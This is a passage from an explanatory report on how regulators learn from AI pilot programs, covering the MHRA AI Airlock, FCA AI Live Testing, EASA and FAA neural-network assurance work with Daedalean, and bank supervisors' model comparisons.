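One of the three was TORTUS, which listens to medical consultations and writes the notes. Its developer tested a safeguard called the Context Guardrail, which stops people from manipulating the software into exceeding its intended purpose. The safeguard significantly reduced the problem in a virtual test but had no significant effect in use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the software. The result is valuable to reviewers because it shows that testing a safeguard with hostile prompts can show that it resists manipulation but reveal little about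 its effect in routine clinical use.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) also says that TORTUS strayed outside its intended purpose in about 39% of real-world notes without active guardrails and 20% with them. That looks like a large effect in the setting where the Context Guardrail supposedly had none, but the figures may cover several safeguards together. A reviewer who wanted to use the finding would need to check the separate case study.

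The programme report ends with 31 recommendations for the MHRA, manufacturers and the private bodies that assess devices in the UK. They include a statutory basis for change control plans, which UK law doesn't yet formally provide, and clearer guidance on when a change to an AI device is significant. None of them is a rule yet. The next round has government funding of £1.2 million a year until 2029, and the MHRA describes turning the findings into lasting regulatory change as one of the round's main challenges (*Advancing AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026).

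The findings also went to a national commission, which published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* in September 2026. The government has not yet responded. If the government adopts a recommendation that both the Airlock and the commission made, it will be hard to tell how much the Airlock contributed.

### AI Live Testing

The FCA's program is for firms that are nearly ready to use an AI system with customers or other businesses. Towers (2026), an FCA head of department, presents it as a way out of "POC paralysis", in which a firm has a working proof of concept but never puts it into service. The company Advai provides the technical help.

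Seven firms joined the first group in October 2025, including Monzo, NatWest and Santander. Their projects included debt resolution, financial advice and complaints handling, according to FX News Group's *FCA works with major firms to test AI safely*. Eight firms started testing in April 2026, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, with projects such as detecting money laundering and letting AI agents make payments. The FCA (2026) calls all eight "new", but Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, was in both groups.

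The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice published on October 19, already includes some of what the FCA learned. It also draws on the FCA's ordinary supervision, its contact with the industry and a separate sandbox for earlier-stage projects. In it, the FCA also warns against relying too much on AI providers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*.

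The FCA may have learned more about poor practice from ordinary supervision than from Live Testing. In Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers warn that the FCA will act on failings it has detected at more than 200 financial companies. Only 14 firms have taken part in Live Testing, and a firm with badly controlled AI has little reason to volunteer.

The program hasn't changed any rules, and the FCA didn't intend it to. The FCA has said it will avoid additional AI regulations and rely on its existing framework. The program can still improve how supervisors apply that framework. But because the FCA has already ruled out new rules, it may find it awkward to report that the existing ones don't work.

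### Programs that do relax the rules

The FDA's newer digital-health pilot, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), goes further than Pre-Cert did. The agency announced it in December 2025 alongside a new Medicare payment program for treating chronic conditions. The FDA said it would choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, such as behavioral health. Those manufacturers can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale, while they collect and report data on how their devices perform.

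TEMPO could produce evidence from dozens of products in actual use, which Pre-Cert lacked. TEMPO also exposes patients to devices that haven't been through the usual review, so the FDA needs to decide in advance what result would make it withdraw a product. Patients who sign up for a digital program may be healthier or more comfortable with technology than other patients, so good results may not carry over.

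The EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. Lawmakers moved the deadline from August 2, 2026, to 2027 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. National authorities must guide and supervise the participants, and small companies can generally take part for free. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act, though it remains liable for any damage it causes.

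The Act also requires the authority to write an exit report on the tests, the results and what it learned. The company can use the report to help show that its product complies, but the public can see it only if both the company and the authority agree. The authority must also send the EU's AI Office an annual report on the sandbox, including lessons learned and any incidents, and publish at least a summary. This duty to share lessons is stronger than any in the US and UK programs, although a vague annual summary would satisfy it.

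### What studies of sandboxes measure

The best-known evidence on sandboxes concerns fundraising and comes from *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), by Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues. They studied the FCA's original sandbox for financial technology firms, which opened in 2016. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that didn't, and their chance of raising any rose by 50%. The researchers argue that entry reassured investors and lowered regulatory costs. This is good evidence that sandboxes help firms, but entry could make a firm more attractive to investors even if the regulator learned nothing from it.

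Agencies often also measure demand. The FCA reported that applications to its sandbox and related services rose 49% from the previous year, which mostly shows that firms find the services useful or expect to.

The Airlock's evaluators came closer to asking what the regulator had learned. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham led the first round's evaluation, which included 29 interview sessions with 25 people and focus groups with the MHRA's team. The research agency Woodnewton evaluated the second round through surveys, interviews and observation, and the MHRA's account of that evaluation cites "clear evidence of organisational learning". Participants were happy with both rounds. Their main complaint about the second was that the MHRA hadn't yet turned the discussions into clear guidance. Technical experts also thought testing should last six to 12 months instead of about five.

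Participants' reports that they learned a lot are weak evidence, though they may well be right. People are poor judges of their own competence, and companies that want a good relationship with a regulator are unlikely to criticize its knowledge. A better study would give the same files, some with planted faults, to reviewers who had worked on a pilot and to similar reviewers who hadn't. If the first group found more faults without raising more false alarms, the pilot probably taught them something. None of these programs has published such a test.

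Pilots can also give regulators an unrepresentative sample of companies. The Airlock needed companies that had their own data and were ready to test, and Macrae noted in an evaluation that the chosen ones were already well advanced in their thinking. A regulator that sees only careful companies learns what good work looks like but gets little practice at spotting bad work. A single case can still be enough to show that a rule is unclear or a test is misleading. For example, the gap between TORTUS's virtual test and ordinary use would be worth knowing about even if TORTUS were the only product in the program. But one product can't show how common the gap is, and an agency needs to know that before it asks every company for an extra trial.

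Companies in a pilot also get benefits that their competitors don't. Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell warned in *The Sandbox Paradox* (2020) that sandboxes can become a form of privilege, with regulators helping the chosen firms compete. Participants in the Airlock said the benefits included a higher public profile and greater legitimacy. They also helped write the test plans, so they had some influence over which problems the MHRA studied.

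The usual responses to concerns about unfair advantage are an open call for applications, a fair selection process and a published report. In the first Airlock round, two people assessed each application independently, and advisory committee members signed declarations of interest. In the second round, micro and small enterprises made up 76% of applicants. These measures help, but competitors still lose time if the report comes out a year later. Participants may also learn things from direct contact with the regulator that aren't in the report.

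### Results that others can use

Many of these problems would be easier to fix before a pilot starts than after it ends. The agency could write down the question, the measures and the result that would count as failure, as a company does for a clinical trial. The FDA had good reasons to explore freely in its first few appraisals, but it could then have set the criteria for the rest. An agency can also check early whether it has the legal power to adopt the method if it works. If it lacks that power, it can still run the pilot to gather evidence for legislators, but it should choose the sample and the measures with them in mind.

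When a program has more suitable applicants than places, the agency could choose among them by lottery. The applicants who miss out would form a fair comparison group, and the lottery would help protect the agency from accusations of favoritism. With only seven places, the comparison would be very imprecise, but the agency could combine several rounds if it used the same measures in each. A lottery would also give the agency less control over the mix of products. The MHRA wanted that control so that it could study several products with the same problem, but it could hold a separate draw for each problem.

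The regulator also needs to see the test data or, better, run some of the tests itself. Companies could agree when they join which results the agency will publish, including failures, and which details will stay confidential. This could avoid a problem with Pre-Cert, where the FDA published its list of useful measures in general terms because some of the companies' information was confidential. Outsiders can't tell which kind of company each measure came from or whether it predicted anything.

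Finally, the agency could test the report on reviewers who weren't involved in the pilot. The FDA did something similar with its appraisal summaries and learned that a summary has to be either very brief or fully detailed. If a reviewer can't use the report to judge a new submission, another agency or a company probably can't use it either.

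## How aviation authorities learn by working through a design with its developer

In July 2019, EASA began working through the design of a neural network with Daedalean, the Swiss start-up developing it. They published a joint report in March 2020, and a year later EASA drew on it for its first guidance on machine learning. EASA and the FAA have since worked through other designs with companies, some for research and some for actual certification.

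### Why tracing the code isn't enough

Suppose an aircraft must show a warning when a tank holds less than 200 kilograms of fuel. A programmer writes a line of code that compares the fuel level with 200, and the programmer records which requirement the line serves. Testers run the code with fuel levels of 199 and 201 kilograms. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. If no test has run a piece of code, either a test is missing or the code serves no requirement.

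Neither check works on a trained network. Engineers can't trace a requirement such as spotting other aircraft to any of the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because no weight stands for a wing or a propeller. Coverage fails because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, as the aerospace engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A single photograph can therefore give 100% coverage, even if the network gets that photograph wrong.

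A small change in a network's input can change its output a lot, according to Monzon Diaz, an Airbus certification expert, in *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation*. A correct answer on one image therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer on a nearly identical one. This difficulty isn't due to randomness, since a fixed network always gives the same output for the same input.

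### Two projects with Daedalean

EASA and Daedalean worked under an "innovation partnership contract", which let them study a question outside any application for approval. Under a disclaimer in the public version of the second report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), nothing in the report is binding advice or a reason to expect certification, and Daedalean keeps the copyright. Such terms should make frank discussion easier, because EASA's staff can suggest a method without having to accept it later, and the company can show an unfinished design. EASA now recommends early, non-binding exchanges to other authorities to avoid late surprises.

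The first project dealt with landing guidance, in which a network finds the runway in camera images. It focused on how to show that a network will perform well on images outside its training data. The second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a system that detects other aircraft. It covered how to move a network from the computers that train it to the ones that run it in flight, how to explain its output, and how to recognize images unlike its training data. Six people from EASA and seven from Daedalean wrote the second report.

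The best-known result is the W-shaped process. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code on the left and back up through testing on the right. The W adds a second V for data and training. Cima and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Requirements management: state what the system, and the network within it, must do.
2. Data management: collect and label data that fit the requirements, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
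3. Learning process management: before training starts, choose the performance measures, the candidate designs and the way to pick a winner.
4. Model training: train the candidates, compare them on the validation set and keep the best.
5. Learning process verification: evaluate that one model on the test set, and pass its failures to the people assessing safety.
6. Model implementation: convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
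7. Inference model verification and integration: check that the converted model is still accurate, runs fast enough and fits in memory.
8. Independent data and learning verification: confirm that the developer used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.
9. Requirements verification: test the whole system against the original requirements.

### One requirement, from data to aircraft

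Suppose a traffic detector must find a light aircraft 2 kilometers away, in daylight, in at least 90% of encounters. (The requirement and the numbers that follow are invented.) This wording determines much of the data the developer needs, including footage of several types of light aircraft at that distance, with the sun high and low, against clouds, fields and hills. The developer also has to split the footage into training and test sets by encounter instead of by image. Neighboring video frames look almost the same, so a network trained on one frame and tested on the next would score too well.

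The developer trains several networks, picks the one that does best on the validation set and runs it on 100 test encounters. It finds the aircraft in 94 of them. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is only 88.5%, so the developer hasn't yet shown a success rate of at least 90%. With 188 successes in 200 encounters, the success rate is the same but the bound rises to 90.5%, which is enough. The requirement therefore also affects how many encounters the developer has to film.

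The 12 misses go to the safety assessors. If most of them happened in front of wooded hills, the detector has a serious weakness that the average doesn't show. False alarms matter too. A network trained to detect aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*. The network's training images had included the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. After finding an error like this, a developer would probably go back to step 2 and add pictures of cones.

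Next, the network has to fit on a small onboard computer, which may mean storing its weights with fewer digits. If the smaller version detects only 182 of the 200 aircraft, the bound falls to about 87%, and the earlier result no longer supports the requirement. The developer can try other conversions, but if it chooses the one that scores best on the same 200 encounters, that score would overstate its performance. Cima and colleagues warn that developers must carefully control any repeated use of the test set.

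A reviewer can follow this chain without being able to interpret the model's weights. The reviewer checks that the dataset covers the requirement, that the developer kept the test encounters out of training, and that the test results come from the version that will fly.

Outsiders couldn't read all of the two sides' work. The first report had 135 pages, and its public extract had 104. The public version of the second report lacked an appendix on whether graphics processors, the chips that commonly run neural networks, could meet aviation's hardware rules. It was left out for confidentiality, according to EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024). Daedalean made the appendix public more than two and a half years after the project ended, so a competitor choosing a processor in 2022 couldn't read an analysis that EASA's staff had already seen.

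### Eighteen approaches in Florida

The FAA also studied Daedalean's landing system and published a 140-page report in May 2022. The agency had two questions, according to Future Transport News' *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, an article by Daedalean. One was whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's own certification process. The other was whether a camera system could serve as a backup when GPS fails, starting as optional safety equipment on small private aircraft.

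FAA staff joined test flights in Florida in March 2021, in an aircraft from Daedalean's partner Avidyne. On two flights, the crew made 18 approaches to runways, some of which were new to the network. Some approaches were in poor daylight, at steep angles or with sharp rolls. Daedalean's chief executive said the system performed well and detected an unfamiliar runway from almost 5 kilometers away.

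Eighteen approaches can expose an obvious fault but can't establish reliability. Even if all 18 had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could be as high as 15%, at the 95% confidence level. Approaches on the same flight also share the same camera and much the same weather, so they provide less evidence than 18 independent trials would. The flights were probably more useful as training for the FAA's staff, who could compare the developer's written evidence with what they saw the system do.

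The FAA then held a series of technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, and drew on them for its 2024 roadmap. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the FAA's approach "bottom-up" because the agency learns from individual applications before it writes general guidance. It wants to begin with functions whose failure would do little harm, and with models that don't change in service. EASA instead prefers to have guidance ready before it approves the first systems.

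### Proofs about a bearing

A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a property holds for every input in a given range. EASA explored them with the supplier Collins Aerospace, under the same kind of contract it had used with Daedalean, and published the results in April 2023.

The example EASA and the developer worked through was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff use it on the ground. An engineer might want to prove that a tiny change in a sensor reading can never turn an estimate of 500 hours into 50. EASA reports that formal methods, with some help from statistics, could support such checks and help assess the quality of the data.

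The methods don't yet scale well to models with very many inputs, a serious limit for camera systems like Daedalean's because each image contains a huge number of pixels. EASA passed the work on to the research project MLEAP, in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to meet EASA's learning assurance objectives. They tested methods on complex aviation examples and proposed a development pipeline that puts the W into practice, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*.

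### From one project to a general rule

A company with a new design can't always wait for a new rule. In the United States, the FAA and an applicant can settle a novel question in an issue paper, which records how the applicant will show that its design meets the existing rules. Collins used one for a network that recommends a cruising altitude. This was deliberately an easy case, because the pilot can ignore the recommendation and the function has assurance level D on a scale that runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The network also does the job of a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, so engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for any test input, which nobody can do for a camera image.

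Collins started with a white paper on the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how such evidence could satisfy the rules. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment, so the agreement already extends a little beyond one product. But it covers only method and doesn't certify anything by itself. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, consider the project a success. They also want authorities to publish more detailed issue papers on common uses of AI, because competitors gain little from an agreement whose terms they can't read.

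EASA can impose a special condition, an extra safety requirement for a design with novel features that the existing rules don't cover properly. Monzon Diaz describes one for machine learning, SC-AI-01, that requires applicants to use EASA's first machine-learning guidance alongside two of the rules for small airplanes. The guidance isn't legally binding on its own, but a company must follow it if the special condition applies to its project. EASA can reuse the condition for the next applicant and improve it as it does so. Unlike the FDA's special controls, the condition doesn't automatically bind later applicants, so EASA has to apply it project by project until it writes a general rule.

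EASA is working toward that rule through a series of concept papers. EASA (2021) says it used findings from both Daedalean projects in the first paper, which covers systems that assist people. The second paper added systems that work together with people, and the guidance grew from 174 pages to 283.

| Step | Date | Time since the first Daedalean project began |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidance on systems that assist people | April 2021 | 1 year 9 months |
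| Guidance extended to systems that work with people | March 2024 | 4 years 8 months |
| First proposed rules | November 2025 | 6 years 4 months |
| Rules in force | None by September 2026 | More than 7 years |

A developer therefore had something to work from in less than two years, but has waited more than seven for a binding rule. The 2025 proposal contains general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026, will apply them to the separate areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, but as of September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A third concept paper, on advanced automation and further AI techniques, was open for comment until August 12,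 2026.

The rules will need a technical standard that engineers can follow. SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The standard, ED-324/ARP6983, has a W-shaped development process similar to EASA's. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told the FAA that they were aiming to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, listed December 31. No final version seems to have appeared yet. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B.

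EASA also worries that the standard will come too late for its rules, while the FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how a company develops a model and gives too little guidance on evaluating the finished one. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for, among other things, the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behavior outside the conditions it was designed for. The objection is reasonable, since a company can document every step well and still produce a poor model. But tests of the finished model are convincing only if the test data was not used in training, and a reviewer has to examine the process to know that. Steps 5 and 7 of the W already require tests of the model, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

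### Still no certificate

Daedalean's traffic detector is probably the furthest along of the projects with a public record. Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval of an airplane version in December 2021, with EASA checking it in parallel, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*. Daedalean applied to EASA for approval of a helicopter version. The company said both authorities were willing to treat the process as a test case for machine learning, according to AIN's *AI and sensors set boost situational awareness* (2025).

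The authorities did much of the checking themselves, although aviation regulators often delegate such work to manufacturers, a practice that drew heavy criticism after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Teams from both authorities made several week-long visits to Daedalean's offices. By June 2025 they had completed two of four audits, and AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported that certification was expected by the end of that year.

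Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI program and co-wrote the second Daedalean report, had mentioned early 2026 as a possible approval date for a traffic detector, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that another candidate for the first approval was a system that warns pilots when they may overrun the runway. In October 2025 the pilots' association AOPA reported that no safety-critical AI had been certified in civil aviation, and there has been no public sign of a certificate since.

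Nearly five years after Avidyne applied, no certificate appears to have been issued. It isn't clear how much of the delay is due to the authorities and how much to the companies, which also had to finish their products. The first certificate will leave the hardest cases open, because the traffic detector has assurance level C and EASA will not accept machine learning at levels A or B for now. EASA also refuses to lower a network's assurance level on the grounds that the network is only a small part of a larger system.

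### One company's design

The W-shaped process began with Daedalean's camera system. It is now part of EASA's guidance, the FAA has studied it with Daedalean, and the draft international standard contains a very similar process. This is valuable for Daedalean. AOPA reported that the company calls the framework it worked out with EASA "universal" and expects other developers to seek its advice on certification. Information capture is an obvious worry, although EASA and Daedalean published most of the first report.

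Although the W came out of work with Daedalean, any company that trains a network on labelled images and then freezes it would need roughly the same nine steps. Machine-learning engineers were separating training, validation and test data long before 2019. The W fits other techniques less well. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, often in a simulator, so there may be no fixed set of labelled examples to check in step 2. EASA left reinforcement learning out of its first two concept papers and took it up only in June 2026, five years after the first draft guidance, so companies with a different kind of system had to wait. This order isn't evidence of Daedalean's influence, because EASA had a sound reason to start with the technique that engineers understood best.

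EASA saw early on that one example wasn't enough. When it published the first report, it said it would next "generalise, abstract, and complement" the results. It chose a different system for the second project and then brought in other partners, including Collins and the companies in MLEAP. It also sought public comment on its guidance and proposed rules. The chairs of the standards committee come from Airbus and Thales, and in August 2025 EUROCAE opened the draft standard to comments from non-members (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). EASA has said it will recognize the standard only if it reflects practices from a wide range of companies and several use cases.

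Most of these safeguards bring in more developers, so they protect well against one company's habits but less well against preferences the whole industry shares, such as a dislike of expensive test flights. The FAA's insistence on evidence about the finished model is a useful check because the FAA is a second regulator with its own view of what counts as proof.

Researchers can also find gaps by trying the process on their own examples. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies it to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. The researchers found that EASA's framework gives limited help in turning assumptions about how an aircraft will operate into evidence for learning assurance. In the traffic example, this means turning "in daylight" into a list of sun angles and backgrounds to film.

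## How bank supervisors learn by comparing models across firms

Bank supervisors oversee many banks whose models do much the same job, such as estimating the chance that a borrower won't repay. They can compare one bank's estimates with another's, and later check both against actual repayments. By contrast, an aviation authority that reviews a traffic detector with its developer gets to know one design very well, but has few others to compare it with.

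### How an examiner reviews one model

Suppose a US bank with $80 billion in assets uses a machine-learning model to estimate the chance that a small business will default on a loan within a year. The examiner starts with the bank's model inventory, which describes the model as a tool for loans of up to $250,000. The examiner then reads a sample of loan files and finds that staff also use the model for loans of up to $2 million.

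The developers trained the model on loans from 2013 to 2019, a period without a recession. They documented this as a limitation, but nobody told the lending staff.

The bank's validators, who didn't build the model, should have caught both problems. The examiner reads their report and checks whether the bank has ever changed a model in response to their criticisms. Validators who have approved forty models in a row without asking for a change probably aren't challenging the developers.

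Finally, the examiner compares the model's predictions with what happened, a step the banking agencies call outcomes analysis. The model predicted 50 defaults among last year's 5,000 loans, and there were 70. It predicted 40 defaults among the 4,000 small loans and there were 42, but among the 1,000 larger loans it predicted 10 and there were 28.

The examiner can write this up as a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to correct. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has published its policy on these findings for the first time, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. The bank might stop using the model for larger loans or build a separate one for them. The examiner then follows up, though it may take another year of defaults to show whether the new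 model works.

Bank examiners get better feedback than FDA reviewers usually do, because a bank has to record its defaults anyway and the examiner is still supervising the bank when they happen. But the examiner relies on the bank's own records, and 28 defaults are enough to reveal only a fairly large error.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

US guidance on model risk management changed little between April 2011 and April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote the 2011 version, known by its Fed label, SR 11-7, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. All three agencies issued its replacement, SR 26-2. The comparison below relies largely on a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

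| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Almost any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic and most fixed rules don't count |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set schedule |
| Validators' independence | Detailed suggestions, such as tying pay to the quality of validation | Enough independence to stay objective |
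| The board's role | Approve policies and review them every year | No specific duties |
| Models from vendors | Get development evidence, validate independently, have a backup plan | Understand the model and monitor its results |
| Size of bank | No threshold at the Fed or OCC; $1 billion at the FDIC | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Departing from the guidance | Consequences unclear | No supervisory criticism |
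| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies say the guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion line that relies heavily on complex models.

The most useful addition is a way to decide how much attention a model deserves. A bank assesses what the agencies call materiality, based on the model's purpose and its exposure, which might be the size of the loan portfolio it affects. The bank may only need to keep an immaterial model on a list and watch for changes that would make it material. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the earlier guidance called materiality important but gave no framework for assessing it.

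In its cover letter, the Federal Reserve credits fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback for the revisions. The agencies don't say which change came from which source. They also issued the text without a public comment period, so outsiders can't count the commenters or trace their requests, as they can with the FDA's drug guidance.

Nearly all the changes make things easier for banks. Examiners may well have learned that yearly reviews of trivial models wasted everyone's time. But banks stood to gain from the same conclusion, and the Fed's priorities were also changing. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said in May that the Fed had spent the past year shifting its attention to "material financial risk" (Federal Reserve (2026)). The agencies could help show whether the changes came from what examiners learned by publishing, without naming banks, how many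 of their past findings concerned models that turned out not to matter.

The promise not to criticize non-compliance could also change what examiners find. According to the summary in FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the promise covers only non-compliance "alone", so examiners can still object to unsafe practices. But under the 2011 guidance, the examiner in the example could have objected as soon as it was clear that nobody had validated the model for larger loans. Now the examiner needs to argue that the missing validation is unsafe, which is much easier once the loans have gone bad.

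Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the agencies to drop other recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. If the policies lead to fewer written findings, supervisors would also have less to compare across banks.

### The same loan at two banks

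Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses. The requirement is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Under international rules from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, a bank can use its own models to estimate the risk if its supervisor approves them. This is one of the few areas where a bank needs permission to use a model.

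For a loan to a company, the bank estimates the probability of default within a year (PD) and the share of the loan it would lose in a default (LGD). The Basel formula turns these into a capital requirement per euro lent:

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × M

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The formula itself sets R, which measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together, and M, which adjusts for the length of the loan. The N(...) term is the share of such borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. Subtracting PD removes the defaults the bank should expect in an ordinary year.

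Suppose two banks each lend €10 million to the same company for two and a half years. Both estimate a loss given default (LGD) of 45%, but Bank A puts the probability of default (PD) at 0.5% and Bank B at 1%.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated PD | 0.5% | 1% |
| Defaults in a one-in-a-thousand year | 9.8% | 14.0% |
| Risk weight (K × 12.5) | 69.6% | 92.3% |
| Risk-weighted assets | €6.96 million | €9.23 million |
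| Minimum capital, at 8% | €557,000 | €739,000 |

Bank B needs about a third more capital than Bank A for an identical loan. Both banks may be honest, since Bank B's data could include a recession that Bank A's data don't cover, or Bank A may know the company better.

An examiner who visits only Bank A would have trouble spotting a mistake in its model. Suppose the bank has 400 borrowers, each with a 0.5% probability of default (PD) over the year, so it expects two defaults but gets four. Even if the model were right, four or more defaults would happen by chance about one year in seven. But if ten banks with 400 such borrowers each expect 20 defaults in total and get 40, the probability of a total that high by chance is less than one in 10,000.

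That calculation treats defaults as independent, which they aren't in a recession. Comparing banks helps here too, because a recession affects every bank's borrowers. If Bank A has twice as many defaults as it predicted, while its competitors predicted theirs correctly for similar borrowers, the economy alone doesn't explain Bank A's error.

The Basel Committee tried such a comparison in 2013, when it had 32 large banks estimate the risk of the same borrowers, mostly governments, banks and large companies. The estimates differed enough to move a bank's capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, although most banks were within a percentage point of 10%. In a wider sample, the committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights to real differences in what the banks held. A bank with an unusually low average may therefore just have unusually safe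 borrowers, so it is useful to compare banks' estimates for the same borrower.

Most of the regulators in the earlier sections have nothing like this. Each maker of eye-screening software tested its product on its own patients, and the FDA compared the results. To copy the bank supervisors, the FDA would have to run every company's software on the same photographs.

### Two hundred investigations

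When the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, it inherited models that national authorities had approved under different practices. Between 2016 and 2021, the ECB checked these models in its Targeted Review of Internal Models, which included 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks.

The inspectors used common methods so that a finding in Spain would mean the same as one in Germany, and the ECB compared results across banks before it made its decisions. It reported more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation. Banks could generally keep using their models but had to fix the problems, and in some cases the ECB imposed limits or extra capital requirements in the meantime. Risk-weighted assets rose by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models under review, which equates to about €22 billion more capital at the 8% minimum.

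These numbers are a good measure of what the comparison changed, and few regulators publish anything as concrete. They don't prove that the new estimates were more accurate. A supervisor can raise risk-weighted assets by insisting on more caution, and only later defaults will show whether the extra caution matched the risk. The ECB also had two aims, correcting errors and getting banks to interpret the rules consistently, and the total combines the effects of both.

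The review also helped banks outside it. The ECB published an early guide to how it interpreted the rules in 2017, tested it in the investigations and issued a fuller version in 2019. Banks building new models could then read what inspectors had come to expect without waiting for an inspection. This process was faster than the one from Daedalean's first project to binding aviation rules, but the ECB already had rules in force and only needed to explain how it would apply them.

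European law also requires supervisors to compare banks' models every year, in an exercise run by the European Banking Authority. They have to look at models that give very different results for the same exposure, and at cases where results vary unusually little. If every bank has used the same overly optimistic data on house prices, their results will agree closely but all be wrong. Lawmakers worried that banks would adjust their models to match the average, and told supervisors not to encourage "herd behaviour".

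One defense is for the supervisor to have its own model. In its annual stress tests, the Federal Reserve runs large banks' data through models it built itself, which gives it an estimate that no bank produced. But if a Fed model is wrong, the same error affects every bank in the test.

### When a low estimate pays

Bank A saves €182,000 in capital on one loan by estimating a lower risk than Bank B. Across a portfolio of billions, such savings give even people who would never falsify data a strong reason to prefer the lower estimate. A model developer can often defend several choices of which years or borrowers to include, and can pick the one that leads to a lower capital requirement.

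Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested whether this happened in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a 2016 working paper. German banks could use their own models to calculate capital requirements from 2007, but supervisors had to approve each model, so banks switched one portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans under its own models and others under standard weights that regulators had set. The researchers compared the two groups using loan-level data.

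Actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates for regulators by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans under the model-based approach also had lower risk weights than loans under the standard weights, but higher default rates and losses. In the Basel formula above, estimating a PD of 1% when the true PD is 2% reduces the capital requirement by about a fifth.

The financial crisis began soon after the switch, so even a model built honestly could have predicted too few defaults. But the crisis also affected the same banks' other loans. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they assessed with their own models, which is stronger evidence. They seem to have known these loans were riskier and priced in that risk, while reporting less risk to the supervisor. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, the researchers also report that banks with more to gain understated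 risk more.

This doesn't show that anyone lied. Banks could choose which portfolios to move first, within a plan agreed with the supervisor, and they may have started with those where the new rules saved the most capital. That would produce some of the same pattern even if no one tampered with the estimates.

Matthew Plosser and João Santos avoided much of this problem in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018) by studying syndicated loans in the United States, where several banks share one loan. Because the borrower is the same, any difference in the risk estimates has to come from the banks. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Across a bank's portfolio, the gap in estimated probability of default could reach a percentage point. Plosser and Santos used essentially the same method as supervisors, and they found a bias that a review of any single bank would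 probably have missed.

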